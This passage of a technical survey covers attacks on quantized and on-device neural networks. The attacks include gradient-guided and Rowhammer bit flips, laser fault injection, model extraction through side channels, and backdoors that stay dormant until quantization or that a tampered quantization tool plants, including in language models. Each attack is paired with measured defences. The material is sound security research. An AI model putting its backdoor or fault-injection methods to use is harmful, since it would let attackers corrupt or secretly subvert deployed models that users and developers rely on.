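| VGG-11, INT4 | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.0 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-18, INT8 | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 6.4 |

In the 32-bit networks, about 1% of the weights in each damaged piece became "not a number" (NaN), which spreads to every result calculated from it. INT8 has no such value. But VGG-11's good result for the middle piece owes much to one layer with about 100 million weights, of which the pulse altered only about 0.6%. Damage to the first piece ruined every network in the table, whatever its format. A microcontroller model usually fits within 4 MB, so one such pulse could hit its first layers along with the rest.

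Breier and colleagues cite 2020 radiation tests by Libano and colleagues on a small digit classifier. A version with 1-bit weights was 39% less sensitive to radiation faults than the full-precision version, but the faults that did affect it were about 12% more likely to cause a wrong classification.

### Chosen flips in the weights

Random bit flips do little damage to a quantized network because few of its weight bits matter much. Rakin and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can find the few that do. Their method uses gradients to find the bit whose flip would raise the network's error most, flips it, and repeats the search on the damaged network. Flipping 13 of the 93 million weight bits in an INT8 ResNet-18 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to about 0.1%. The attack took 11 flips on ResNet-50 and 17 on AlexNet, an older classifier.

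Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference to the number of flips needed. The location of the flips mattered more. In VGG-16, 20 flips in the first layer cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%, because an early error passes through all the later layers. Rakin and colleagues also tried training networks to tolerate flips, but this didn't make them more robust, because there were so many bits that the search could always find some the training hadn't covered.

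These flips were simulated, on the assumption that an attacker could flip any bit. DeepHammer (Yao et al., 2020) removed that assumption by using Rowhammer to flip bits on real computers. It reduced 12 networks to random guessing within minutes, with 2 to 24 flips each. The attacker needed to know the weights, have read access to the model file and run a program on the same machine. Extra flips outside the chosen set made the damage smaller. All the flips were in working memory, so reloading the model would remove them.

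An attack can also leave most of the model's answers unchanged. Abumandour describes one in which flipping 27 bits made a ResNet-18 assign every test image of one class to another class the attacker chose, with little effect on overall accuracy. A routine accuracy test might not reveal this.

### Laser experiments on microcontrollers

Most microcontrollers have no DRAM, so Rowhammer doesn't work on them, but attackers can cause faults with a laser. In early experiments, researchers used a laser to make the processor skip instructions. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes a test on the 8-bit chip of an Arduino Uno. It took 5 to 15 faults to cause a misclassification, and the attack was less effective on networks with more neurons.

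In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) aimed a laser at the flash memory, where a microcontroller stores a model's weights. On a 32-bit chip with 128 KB of flash, they could repeatably set a chosen bit to 1 as the processor read it, without changing the stored value. With two laser beams, they could set two bits at once. The experiment used test values rather than a network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose.

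The laser could turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0, which limits the damage. Setting the top bit turns a weight of 0.05 into −1.23, as in the first worked case. But a negative weight already has its top bit set, and setting any of its other bits only brings it closer to zero. *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (Dumont, 2023) therefore selected the most sensitive bits using simulations that include this limit. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* also reports that laser faults on a chip of this type altered several weights as they loaded and caused misclassifications.

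Faults in the program's execution can cause errors even if every weight is correct. Breier and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on an INT8 network in which using a laser or an electromagnetic pulse to skip a single instruction could change the network's answer.

### The numbers that stay at 32 bits

The attacks on weights require a careful search for which bits to flip. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) show in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that an attacker can skip this search by flipping bits in the values that quantization leaves at high precision. These values are mainly the biases in image and sound classifiers, and they include the normalization weights in language models.

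Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time. In a ResNet-18 that scored 95.9% on CIFAR-10, a flip in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. The median loss from a flip in the 8-bit weights was zero. A typical flip in the high-precision numbers changed 54% of the network's activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in the weights.

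Accidental flips rarely hit the 32-bit numbers in a large network, because those numbers take up so little memory. In the six classifiers tested, the 8-bit weights held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits. The lowest share was in DS-CNN, a speech-command recogniser with only 22,600 parameters, which kept the other 9.7% of its bits at 32-bit precision. A few dozen random flips across the whole model reduced its accuracy to chance level in a third of runs. Quantization may therefore protect the very small networks that suit microcontrollers less than it protects large ones.

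The deliberate attack has these conditions:

- The attacker can run an ordinary program, without special privileges, on the machine that runs the model.
- The attacker knows the network's architecture, including the sizes of its layers, but not its parameters or data.
- The high-precision numbers are in DRAM that the two programs share.
- The memory has cells that Rowhammer can flip, and the attacker can get around its built-in protection.

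Assuming every attempted flip succeeds, the attack used up to 32 flips and reduced the six classifiers to random guessing in at least 89.8% of runs. Four of them typically needed 2 to 4 flips, while ResNet-50 needed 14. For four language models, the success rate was at least 81.5% with up to 64 flips. The language models needed more flips because their high-precision numbers are floating-point, and flipping a fraction bit does little harm.

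On a real server, the attack brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 points of random guessing. Rowhammer has also worked on phones and embedded systems, but this attack has not been demonstrated on either.

Even with 4-bit or 6-bit weights, the attack still succeeded in at least 94.6% of runs, because the biases and normalization weights kept their precision. In his 2024 thesis, Abumandour had already found the same weakness, but with less damage per flip. It took a median of 14 flips to reduce DenseNet121, another image classifier, to random guessing, and no practical number of flips did this to ResNet-50. The damage evidently depends on the network and how the developer converted it.

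### Defences against each attack

Many defences were designed against attacks that search for weight bits to flip, and they do little to protect the 32-bit numbers. The table combines results from *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024), work by Abumandour and colleagues, and Abumandour's thesis.

| Defence | Chosen flips in the weights | Flips in the 32-bit numbers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
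| Encoding (DeepNcode) | 11 to 12 times as many flips needed in 8-bit models | Not covered | 50–75% more storage for 8-bit weights |
| Checksums (RADAR) | Detects 96.1% | Not covered | 5.6 KB and about 1% more time for ResNet-18 |
| Range restriction (Ranger) | – | No change in the attack's success | A limit check after each activation layer |
| Multiple exits (Aegis) | Up to 38 times as many flips needed | 6 flips instead of 4 | Over three times the storage for small networks |
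| Three copies of the 32-bit numbers | Not covered | Seriously damaged runs fall from 100% to 0.4% in the two worst cases | Up to 8.2% more storage and 0.3% more time on average |

Encoding stores each weight as a longer string of bits. In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so one flip turns one into the other. Velčický and colleagues replace these two strings with 7-bit strings that differ from each other in every position. Any two valid strings in their code differ in at least three positions, so one or two flips always produce an invalid string that the decoder can detect. In the attacks they analysed, 80% of the changes to 8-bit weights involved the top bit. They therefore assign strings that differ in as many positions as possible to values that differ only in that bit.

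Checksums detect changes to the weights rather than making them harder. RADAR stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights and recalculates it while the model runs. Velčický and colleagues point out that an attacker who can also flip the checksum defeats the check, so the checksums need protected memory on the chip. HASHTAG compares cryptographic hashes instead, and it detected every attack on ResNet-18 with 1.8 KB of extra memory. HASHTAG checks the layers that a gradient search would choose, and RADAR guards the top bits of the 8-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues argue that their attack avoids both, though they didn't test this. A developer could close the gap by also checking the biases and normalization weights, which would add only a few kilobytes of data on a small model.

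Range restriction works well for full-precision parameters. Abumandour's version records a model's smallest and largest parameters and resets the top exponent bit of any value outside that range. In the full-precision DS-CNN, this cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 52% to 8%, and the other five networks ended below 3%. The method increased running time by 2.5% on average.

Ranger limits activations rather than parameters, and INT8 models already limit activations. The bias in the third worked case makes its channel output 5.1, which is a normal value for the layer, so a limit of 5.1 does not change it. In 91% of the activation layers that Abumandour and colleagues examined, Ranger's limits were identical to the INT8 range. Stricter limits for each channel lowered the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed above 96% on the other five classifiers.

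The Aegis defense adds small classifiers, called exits, at several depths and picks one at random to answer each input, so damage to a late layer affects only some of the answers. But most of the vulnerable biases in ResNet-18 are in its early layers, which feed at least eight of the nine exits. Abumandour and colleagues trained the exits on flips from their attack, and the attack still reduced the network to random guessing in 99% of runs, with a median of 10 flips.

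Keeping three copies is the only defence in the table that directly protects the weak spot. Before using a bias, the software compares the copies and takes the majority value, so a single flip has no effect. In the thesis, 32 random flips in the high-precision numbers of DS-CNN or ResNet-8, a small image classifier, always removed at least a tenth of the model's accuracy. With three copies, this happened in 0.4% of runs. An attacker who can flip the same bit in two copies can still corrupt the value, and a gradient search can still find damaging flips in the 8-bit weights.

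### What suits a microcontroller

A microcontroller usually runs one program and shares no memory with other people's software, so the remaining risks are accidental bit flips and attacks by people who have the device and fault-injection equipment.

Keeping three copies of the biases is a good first defence against accidental bit flips. ResNet-8 has 1.4 KB of high-precision numbers, so two more copies take 2.8 KB. The reported running times come from a simulated 1 GHz processor with DRAM, so a developer would have to measure the delay on a slower chip. A checksum would catch errors in the 8-bit weights. If the faulty copy is in working memory, the device can reload it from flash, but errors in ageing flash require a spare copy or an error-correcting code.

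Encoding is practical when the chip has enough flash to hold the larger model. It increases model size by half, so ResNet-8 would grow from 96 KB to 144 KB and still fit easily in 1 MB of flash, but a 700 KB model would grow to 1,050 KB and no longer fit. Aegis takes too much storage for most microcontrollers. Adding range restriction to an INT8 model brings little benefit.

Laser attacks are harder to stop. Dumont and colleagues caused faults as data was read from flash, leaving the stored data unchanged, so a check of the stored file, including one by secure boot, could pass while the network ran with wrong weights. The device would have to check each value when using it, by decoding it or reading it twice. A well-equipped attacker might repeat the fault on the second read or make the processor skip the check. Velčický and colleagues assume that the decoding program stays intact because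 it is usually in flash, which Rowhammer can't reach, but a laser can reach flash.

Before release, a developer can run the attackers' own search to find the most sensitive weights and give them extra protection, as Abumandour suggests. The developer can also use formal verification to check whether a given number of flips can change an answer. Protecting one set of bits isn't enough. Yao and colleagues found that a single model can have many sets whose flips would disable it.

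## Can a model stored on someone else's device be kept secret and unaltered?

A developer can make a model harder to copy or alter, but today's protections are all partial because someone who controls the device has time, privacy and access to its memory.

Theft costs the developer money and makes the model easier to attack, because anyone who has the file can mount white-box attacks on every device that uses it. Phone models in the TensorFlow Lite format come without the means to compute gradients, but *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) found that they still contain the architecture and weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversion tool restored gradients in 92.6% of 244 such models. PGD then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for black-box attacks. Keeping the file secret protects the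 model less than this gap suggests, because an attacker can also build a substitute from the model's outputs. The same paper reports that one such attack succeeded 67% of the time on average across ten real apps.

An attacker can also use the file to work out what to change. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, an attack that adds a branch to a finished model to detect a chosen object in the image and change the model's answer when it appears. The attack worked on 54 of 116 Android apps and needed no training data. The attacker still has to get the altered app onto a victim's phone. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical in most cases, but an unattended camera on an outside wall is easier to reach than a phone.

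### How often the file can be taken

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from US and Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. Sun and colleagues then ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and copied the decrypted models from memory, which worked for 66% of the apps. They deliberately used simple methods, so they consider the results conservative.

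Many apps shared the same models, so 18 of the recovered models could affect 347 apps. Some of the models recognised faces or checked that the camera was seeing a live person rather than a photograph, so a thief could use them to look for ways past an identity check.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a later, larger study from 2024, in which Nayan and colleagues examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Searching the app packages succeeded for 49% of all models and 34% of distinct ones. Sun and colleagues counted apps rather than models, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether protection improved. Nayan and colleagues also found that methods for copying models from memory often failed on real apps, even when they had worked in the laboratory.

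Another tool, DeMistify, avoids much of this difficulty by finding and running the parts of an app that load and call the model. It reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Encryption therefore stops some tools and slows others down. Developers should assume attackers have the file when they test a model's robustness.

### Side channels

A running chip leaks information through its power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing. A large convolution draws more power for longer than a small layer, so a recording of the chip's power use during one run shows roughly where each layer starts and how big it is. The currents that draw this power also create electromagnetic fields that a probe near the chip can pick up.

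Individual weights leave fainter traces. Switching a wire between 0 and 1 takes energy, so the power used by a multiplication depends slightly on the bits of the weight. An attacker can record the power use over many runs and check which weight value best explains the differences. An INT8 weight has only 256 possible values.

Timing can leak information about a model to other programs on the same device. Programs share a small, fast memory called a cache, and one program can time its own reads to infer which parts another has used. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that cache timing made model extraction up to 5.8 times as effective on edge devices. In another experiment, researchers identified a model's architecture with 97.2% accuracy from the running times of operations on a phone's graphics processor, even when the operations' names were hidden.

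Most of these published attacks recover the architecture rather than the weights, but the architecture is enough for Abumandour and colleagues' bit-flip attack on the 32-bit numbers. Side channels are also hard to close on small chips. Masking hides a calculation's traces by mixing in random numbers, but it takes too much computation for microcontrollers, according to a 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise.

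### What the protections cost

The table gives overheads from the *SoK* survey and, for ConvShatter, from *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026). A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the device's other software.

| Protection | Purpose | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (ModelObfuscator) | Hides the structure and weights | About 1% more time, 20% more memory and 3 to 60 MB more storage | The model still has to run |
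| App-specific key (MMGuard) | Blocks copied or altered models | 449 ms longer to start, on average | Attackers can alter the checking code |
| Whole language model in a TEE (TZ-LLM) | Hides weights and user data | 5–28% longer to the first token, then 1–5% more time | Answers still leave the TEE |
| Hidden weights with a TEE (ConvShatter) | Hides weights from the graphics processor | About 29% fewer images per second | Answers still leave the TEE |
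| Watermark (THEMIS) | Identifies stolen copies | Up to 12.8% lower accuracy | Does not prevent theft |

Encryption at rest protects the stored file, but the device has to decrypt the model to use it. On a phone, this leaves a readable copy in memory, where Sun and colleagues found it. A microcontroller with 1 MB of flash and 320 KB of working memory can store a 700 KB model but can't hold the whole decrypted copy in working memory. Unless the chip has hardware that decrypts flash as it reads, the software must decrypt the weights piece by piece during every run. Many microcontrollers also have a simpler option, a setting that blocks outside access to the flash. Huckelberry and colleagues' survey lists this kind of protection as practical.

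Obfuscation gives a model's parts meaningless names, adds unnecessary layers or turns the file into program code. Sun and colleagues point out that a thief can still run an obfuscated model, even without understanding it. The *SoK* survey notes that watching a model run can reveal what the tool ModelObfuscator hid in it. ModelObfuscator's successor, DynaMO, cut the share of extractable weights from 98.8% to 52.5%, but used 28% more memory.

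### Running a model in a trusted execution environment

The most common TEE on phones and microcontrollers is Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a secure world and a normal world. If the whole model runs in the secure world, even a compromised operating system can't read the weights. However, the secure world usually can't use the graphics processor or NPU, so the model runs slowly. *Amulet* (2025) moves most of the work to the normal world, which made it 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the secure world. TZ-LLM avoids the slowdown by giving the secure world controlled access to the NPU, but that requires changes to the phone's system software.

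Many schemes put only part of the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) tested how well thieves could copy models protected in this way. In one CIFAR-10 test, the copy of an unprotected model reached 83.7% accuracy. The copy still reached 77.2% when DarkneTZ kept the most sensitive layers in the TEE, and 83.6% with ShadowNet, which disguises the weights it sends outside the TEE. A thief who could only query the model made a copy with 24.4% accuracy.

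These schemes failed because developers often start from a public model and train it further. The final weights stay close to the public ones, so a thief can use the public model to fill in missing layers or undo a simple disguise.

ConvShatter, the method in *MirageNet*, is meant to break this resemblance. It splits each filter W of a convolution into a leftover part B and a mixture of random filters P_k that the whole layer shares:

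W = B + Σ α_k P_k

The graphics processor holds B, the shared filters and decoys in a shuffled order. The TEE keeps the coefficients α_k and the correct order. For example, if a single weight is 0.7, the shared value is 0.5 and the coefficient is 0.6, then B holds the leftover, 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. For an input of 2, the graphics processor returns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The TEE combines them as 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.4, which equals 0.7 × 2.

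The TEE also hides the layer's input x by adding a random mask m. Convolution is linear, so the TEE can remove the mask's effect afterwards:

W∗(x + m) − W∗m = W∗x

Zheng and colleagues divided the accuracy of a thief's copy by that of a copy made through queries alone. Averaged over several networks, the ratio was 2.60 with no protection, 1.95 with ShadowNet, 1.14 with an earlier scheme called GroupCover, and 0.56 with ConvShatter. The last figure overstates the protection, because a thief could ignore the disguised weights and just query the model, which would bring the ratio back to 1. Still, the result suggests that the disguised weights didn't help this attack.

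ConvShatter processed 71% as many images per second as the unprotected baseline, compared with 56% for GroupCover. The detailed speed results cover only AlexNet, running at thousands of images per second, so they are weak evidence of how fast ConvShatter would run on a small embedded board. The paper also assumes that the TEE leaks nothing.

Calculating W∗m in advance saves time, but it encourages developers to reuse masks. If two inputs have the same mask, subtracting one masked input from the other cancels the mask. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in language-model schemes that use precomputed noise. Another recent scheme, ArrowCloak, hides the direction of weight vectors to prevent comparison with public models. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that broke it using a different regularity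 in the weights. A developer who relies on a disguise may need to replace it after the devices are sold.

### Integer chips and small secure memories

Masks work well when a number can grow without losing precision, but INT8 has a fixed range. Suppose an activation is stored as 100 and the mask is 90. The sum is 190, which an INT8 chip clips to 127. Subtracting the mask then gives 37 instead of 100. The developer could leave room for the mask by storing activations on a coarser grid, but this would reduce accuracy.

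An NPU may also rescale, round and apply ReLU before it returns a result. The TEE can't remove the mask exactly after rounding, and ReLU may already have replaced the result with zero. Splitting weights causes a similar problem, because each part must be rounded to the integer grid.

*TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that earlier schemes for splitting a model between the TEE and an accelerator were incompatible with quantization. TSQP, a 2025 scheme, instead uses quantization, leaving the 8-bit weights outside the TEE and keeping their scales inside. A thief may see the integer 47 but not know that it stands for 0.235. But if a public model has a weight of 0.24 in the same place, the thief can estimate the scale as 0.24/47, or about 0.0051. TSQP therefore uses quantization-aware training to make the weights less similar to public ones.

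The scales fit in almost any secure memory. A layer with 64 output channels has 64 scales, which take 256 bytes at 32 bits each. But the TEE also has to receive the layer's 32-bit totals before it can rescale them, and these take 256 KB if the layer produces a 32-by-32 grid for each channel. *Amulet* identifies this transfer as a major delay in TSQP. Some NPUs may not be able to return the totals at all, because they rescale them internally.

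Low-end microcontrollers have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), so a whole network generally won't fit. Splitting the network between the secure and normal worlds means putting the software that runs it in the secure world too, which adds code that might contain security flaws. Each switch between the two worlds also interrupts the calculation.

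### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

Encryption hides a model but doesn't necessarily show whether someone has changed it. To detect changes, a developer signs a hash of the model file with a private key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does. The device recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature using the matching public key.

The check is useful only if the software performing it is genuine. Secure boot starts with code that is fixed in the chip. That code checks the next program before running it, and each program checks the one after it. With remote attestation, the device also sends a server a report of the software it has loaded, signed with a key that the hardware protects.

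These methods can work on small devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a microcontroller scheme that produces separate signed reports on the device and the model. IoTCloak uses debugging hardware to detect attempts to write to the memory that holds the model, and checks hashes of areas the hardware can't monitor. Hashing takes longer for larger models, so frequent checks can delay a device that has to respond quickly.

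A valid signature shows that the file is the one the developer released, including any flaws it had then. It doesn't stop someone from copying the file and running it on hardware that skips the check. Checking the file at startup also misses some later faults, such as laser faults that alter weights as the processor reads them.

### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner prove that a model was stolen. The owner changes the model so that it gives a particular, unusual answer to secret test images, such as photographs with a small square in one corner. If a competitor's app gives the same answers to these images, it probably contains the stolen model.

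Many developers don't know how to add watermarks, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, designed a tool that app stores can use to add them to finished apps. It extracts the model, rebuilds it in a form that allows changes, calculates new values for selected weights without training, and puts the model back. It worked on 327 of 403 Android apps (81%), including apps for recognising skin cancer and detecting safety gear. The main drawback is reduced accuracy. The *SoK* survey, which has the same first author, reports losses of up to 12.8% when the tool has no label data for the model.

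A thief may be able to defeat the watermark test by converting the model to another format or changing how the app handles its inputs and answers. The watermark also creates a risk in safety-critical products, because it is a deliberately planted wrong answer and someone who discovers the trigger could use it as a backdoor.

### Google's enclave and Microsoft's guidance

On phones, TrustZone is mostly closed to outside developers because a flaw in one program there could endanger the others. Android's alternative is a protected virtual machine, a small separate system with its own memory. A layer of software called a hypervisor isolates it from Android. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework (AVF) overview*, this isolation holds even if Android is compromised.

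In October 2026, Google announced AISeal, which builds on this technology. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a vault for the personal data that an AI assistant uses, such as messages and calendar entries. The assistant is meant to search the data and run a model inside the vault, so that only the final answer leaves it. Google plans to add the models through an integration with AICore, its Android service for on-device models.

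AISeal is meant to protect the user's data, but its virtual machines could also keep models secret. *AnBridge*, by Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, presents a way to move an app's existing AI code into such a virtual machine to protect both the developer's model and the user's data. Calls from the virtual machine back to the app added 2–5% to network delays and 14% to the time for displaying images. These figures don't measure how fast a model runs inside the virtual machine. The design doesn't address side channels or attacks through the model's answers, and a compromised Android system can still shut the virtual machine down.

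Microsoft's guidance *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) aims to protect both the provider's model and the customer's data. Microsoft recommends that a verifier check attestation and provenance records before releasing weights, keys or data to a device. Attestation shows whether the device is running approved software, and provenance records show where the model and its other components came from and how they were built. Microsoft warns that an approved device can load a tampered model, and a genuine model can run on a compromised device.

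A factory camera, for example, might receive its model encrypted. The camera would send a signed report of its software to a server, which would release the key if the report matched an approved list. Microsoft also recommends hardware that protects the model while it runs, including on the path to the graphics processor or NPU. Many small devices lack such hardware, and Microsoft's guidance includes no measurements of cost.

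Microsoft treats this release as a lease that the device has to renew with fresh evidence. Devices without a connection need to check the evidence locally, and should postpone risky operations when they can't get acceptable evidence. A factory camera may be able to wait, but a car still has to brake after its lease expires. Its developer would need either a lease that outlasts any likely network failure or a simpler backup system that can stop the car safely. However, a longer lease gives someone who compromises the car more time to copy the model.

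## Does a safety check passed before quantization still hold afterwards?

A developer who tests a full-precision model and then quantizes it has not tested the model that ships. Safety results may not carry over, even though ordinary accuracy usually changes little at 8 bits. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, notes that developers often test quantized language models for quality first and for safety "only later, if at all". Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, give a practical reason for testing the full-precision model. It can supply many kinds of device, so a single inspection seems to cover every version made from it.

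A safety check passed before quantization does not always hold afterwards. Quantization can activate a fault that someone planted in the model, and it can also introduce one by accident.

### How a backdoor can stay hidden until rounding

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. Ordinary backdoors work at full precision, so a test at full precision might find them. A dormant backdoor has no effect until someone quantizes the model.

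Dormant backdoors are possible because many different weights round to the same integer. At a scale of 0.005, for example, every weight between 0.2325 and 0.2375 becomes 47. Moving a weight within this interval slightly changes the full-precision model but not the quantized one. Across millions of weights, these small shifts can together change the full-precision model's behaviour. An attacker who controls training can therefore look for a full-precision model that does not respond to the trigger but rounds to one that does. For the same weights, INT4 intervals are about 18 times wider than INT8 intervals, so the attacker can move each weight further without changing the quantized model.

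Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two full-precision models can behave differently and still round to identical integers. Good behaviour at full precision therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour after rounding. They call this weakness the "validation-deployment gap".

There is a limit to what small weight changes can do. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, show that a change Δθ in the weights can alter a network's answer only if

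γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

Here γ is the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the next-highest score. L is the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights, and ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the weight change. If γ is 4 and L is 2, the weights have to move by at least 1.41 to change the answer. Rounding a million weights at a scale of 0.0025 moves each by at most 0.00125 and all of them together by at most 1.25, so the answer cannot change. At a scale of 0.005, the total can reach 2.5, and the guarantee no longer applies.

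The bound covers one input at a time, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the margin for an image that contains it. It also assumes that only the weights change, but most integer chips round the activations too.

### Backdoors that appear at 8 and 4 bits

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, planted dormant backdoors in image classifiers, with a white square of 4 by 4 pixels as the trigger. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class on CIFAR-10, and the same networks' accuracy on clean images (all in %).

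| Network | Trigger success, 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Clean accuracy, 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 96.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 81.6 |
| ResNet18 | 11.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 79.8 |

A tenth of the CIFAR-10 images already belong to the chosen class, so a success rate of 9% to 11% is probably close to that of a clean model. The backdoor in VGG16 was partly visible at full precision and was no stronger at 8 bits. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, all three backdoors worked at 8 bits, with success rates of 94% to 99%, up from 0.4% to 22% at full precision.

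When Hong and colleagues quantized 40 networks with standard backdoors, however, the backdoors' success rate changed by about 10 percentage points on average.

Testing the accuracy of the quantized model would not expose most of these backdoors. At 8 bits, the compromised ResNet18 was only 1.9 points less accurate on clean images than at full precision. The same team also built attacks without a trigger, and these varied in how easy they were to notice:

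- One cut ResNet18's accuracy from 93.2% to 10.0% at 8 bits, which any test of the quantized model would reveal.
- Another made the 8-bit version misclassify every image of one class, while its accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 92.4%.
- A third targeted a single picture. The 8-bit ResNet18 gave the attacker's chosen answer in nine attempts out of ten, against two out of ten at full precision, and overall accuracy did not fall.

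Ma and colleagues showed that standard conversion tools can activate a dormant backdoor. They tested TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile on three networks and three image datasets. The trigger had no effect at full precision but worked almost every time after INT8 conversion. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the software would not solve the problem, because post-training quantization itself causes it.

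Retraining all of a model's layers can remove a dormant backdoor. When Hong and colleagues did this to the backdoored ResNet18 with a small part of the training data, the trigger's success at 8 bits fell to 11.0%. The same retraining raised the 8-bit accuracy of the separate ResNet18, the target of the attack on accuracy, from 10.0% to 93.4%. Retraining only the last layer did not remove the attack on accuracy. A model adapted to a new task in this way scored about 74% at full precision but 20% to 24% after quantization. A developer who downloads a public model and retrains only its last layer could therefore inherit the fault.

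Adding random noise to the full-precision weights is a remedy that takes less work, but the evidence on it conflicts. Ma and colleagues recommend the noise, which can push weights into different rounding intervals. Hong and colleagues added noise about as large as the rounding errors, and the trigger still worked 98% of the time at 8 bits. The two teams built their backdoors by different methods, so noise may remove one kind and not the other.

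### A clean model and a tampered tool

An attacker can also leave the original model alone and tamper with the software that quantizes it. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this threat. The malicious code could be in an open-source library or be run by a company that offers quantization as a service.

The attack exploits the choice between rounding a weight up and rounding it down. The weight of 0.237 from the first worked example falls at 47.4 on the INT8 grid and normally becomes 47, but a tool can round it to 48 instead. Genuine tools sometimes do this because rounding some weights away from the nearest value can improve accuracy, so unusual rounding doesn't prove tampering. The malicious tool rounds the weights in a combination that creates a backdoor and keeps most of the accuracy. It needs no data beyond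 the small unlabelled sample that the developer supplies for setting the activation ranges.

The table gives some of the results on images (%). ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier.

| Network and images | Trigger success, 4-bit | Trigger success, 8-bit | Accuracy, ordinary 8-bit | Accuracy, tampered 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 35.1 | 92.1 | 88.9 |
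| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 78.5 | 95.3 | 53.4 | 20.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 61.3 | 91.1 | 90.5 |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 89.9 | 98.5 | 50.7 | 41.1 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| ViT, Tiny ImageNet | 100.0 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 74.7 |

At 4 bits, the tampered image models were at most 1.9 points less accurate than ordinary quantized ones. The attack is harder at 8 bits because choosing the other integer changes a weight by only about 1/127 of the largest weight, compared with 1/7 at 4 bits. The attack had a high success rate on ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet, but it reduced accuracy by 33 points, which a developer would notice. On ViT, it reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The attack also worked on BERT, a language model that the team used to classify text, with success rates of 85% to 100% at 4 bits.

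No inspection of the original model can find this backdoor, because the original is clean. A digital signature doesn't help either if the developer signs the file after quantizing it with the tampered tool. If the tool is deterministic, a developer can quantize the model again on a separate, trusted installation, compare the integers, and investigate any differences.

### Scanning a quantized model for backdoors

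Several detectors look for signs of a backdoor in a finished model. For each class, Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested Neural Cleanse and four other backdoor detectors on two ResNet-18 classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs. Both classifiers had an ordinary backdoor that worked at every precision.

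| Precision | Detections in 10 tests | Trigger success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Trigger success, traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| INT8 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| INT4, simulated | 1 | 91.0 | 99.3 |

All five detectors failed on the INT8 models, but four of them had already failed at full precision. The fifth, Neural Cleanse, produced all three of the full-precision detections. The evidence that quantization defeats detectors therefore comes from one detector, one type of backdoor and two models of the same design.

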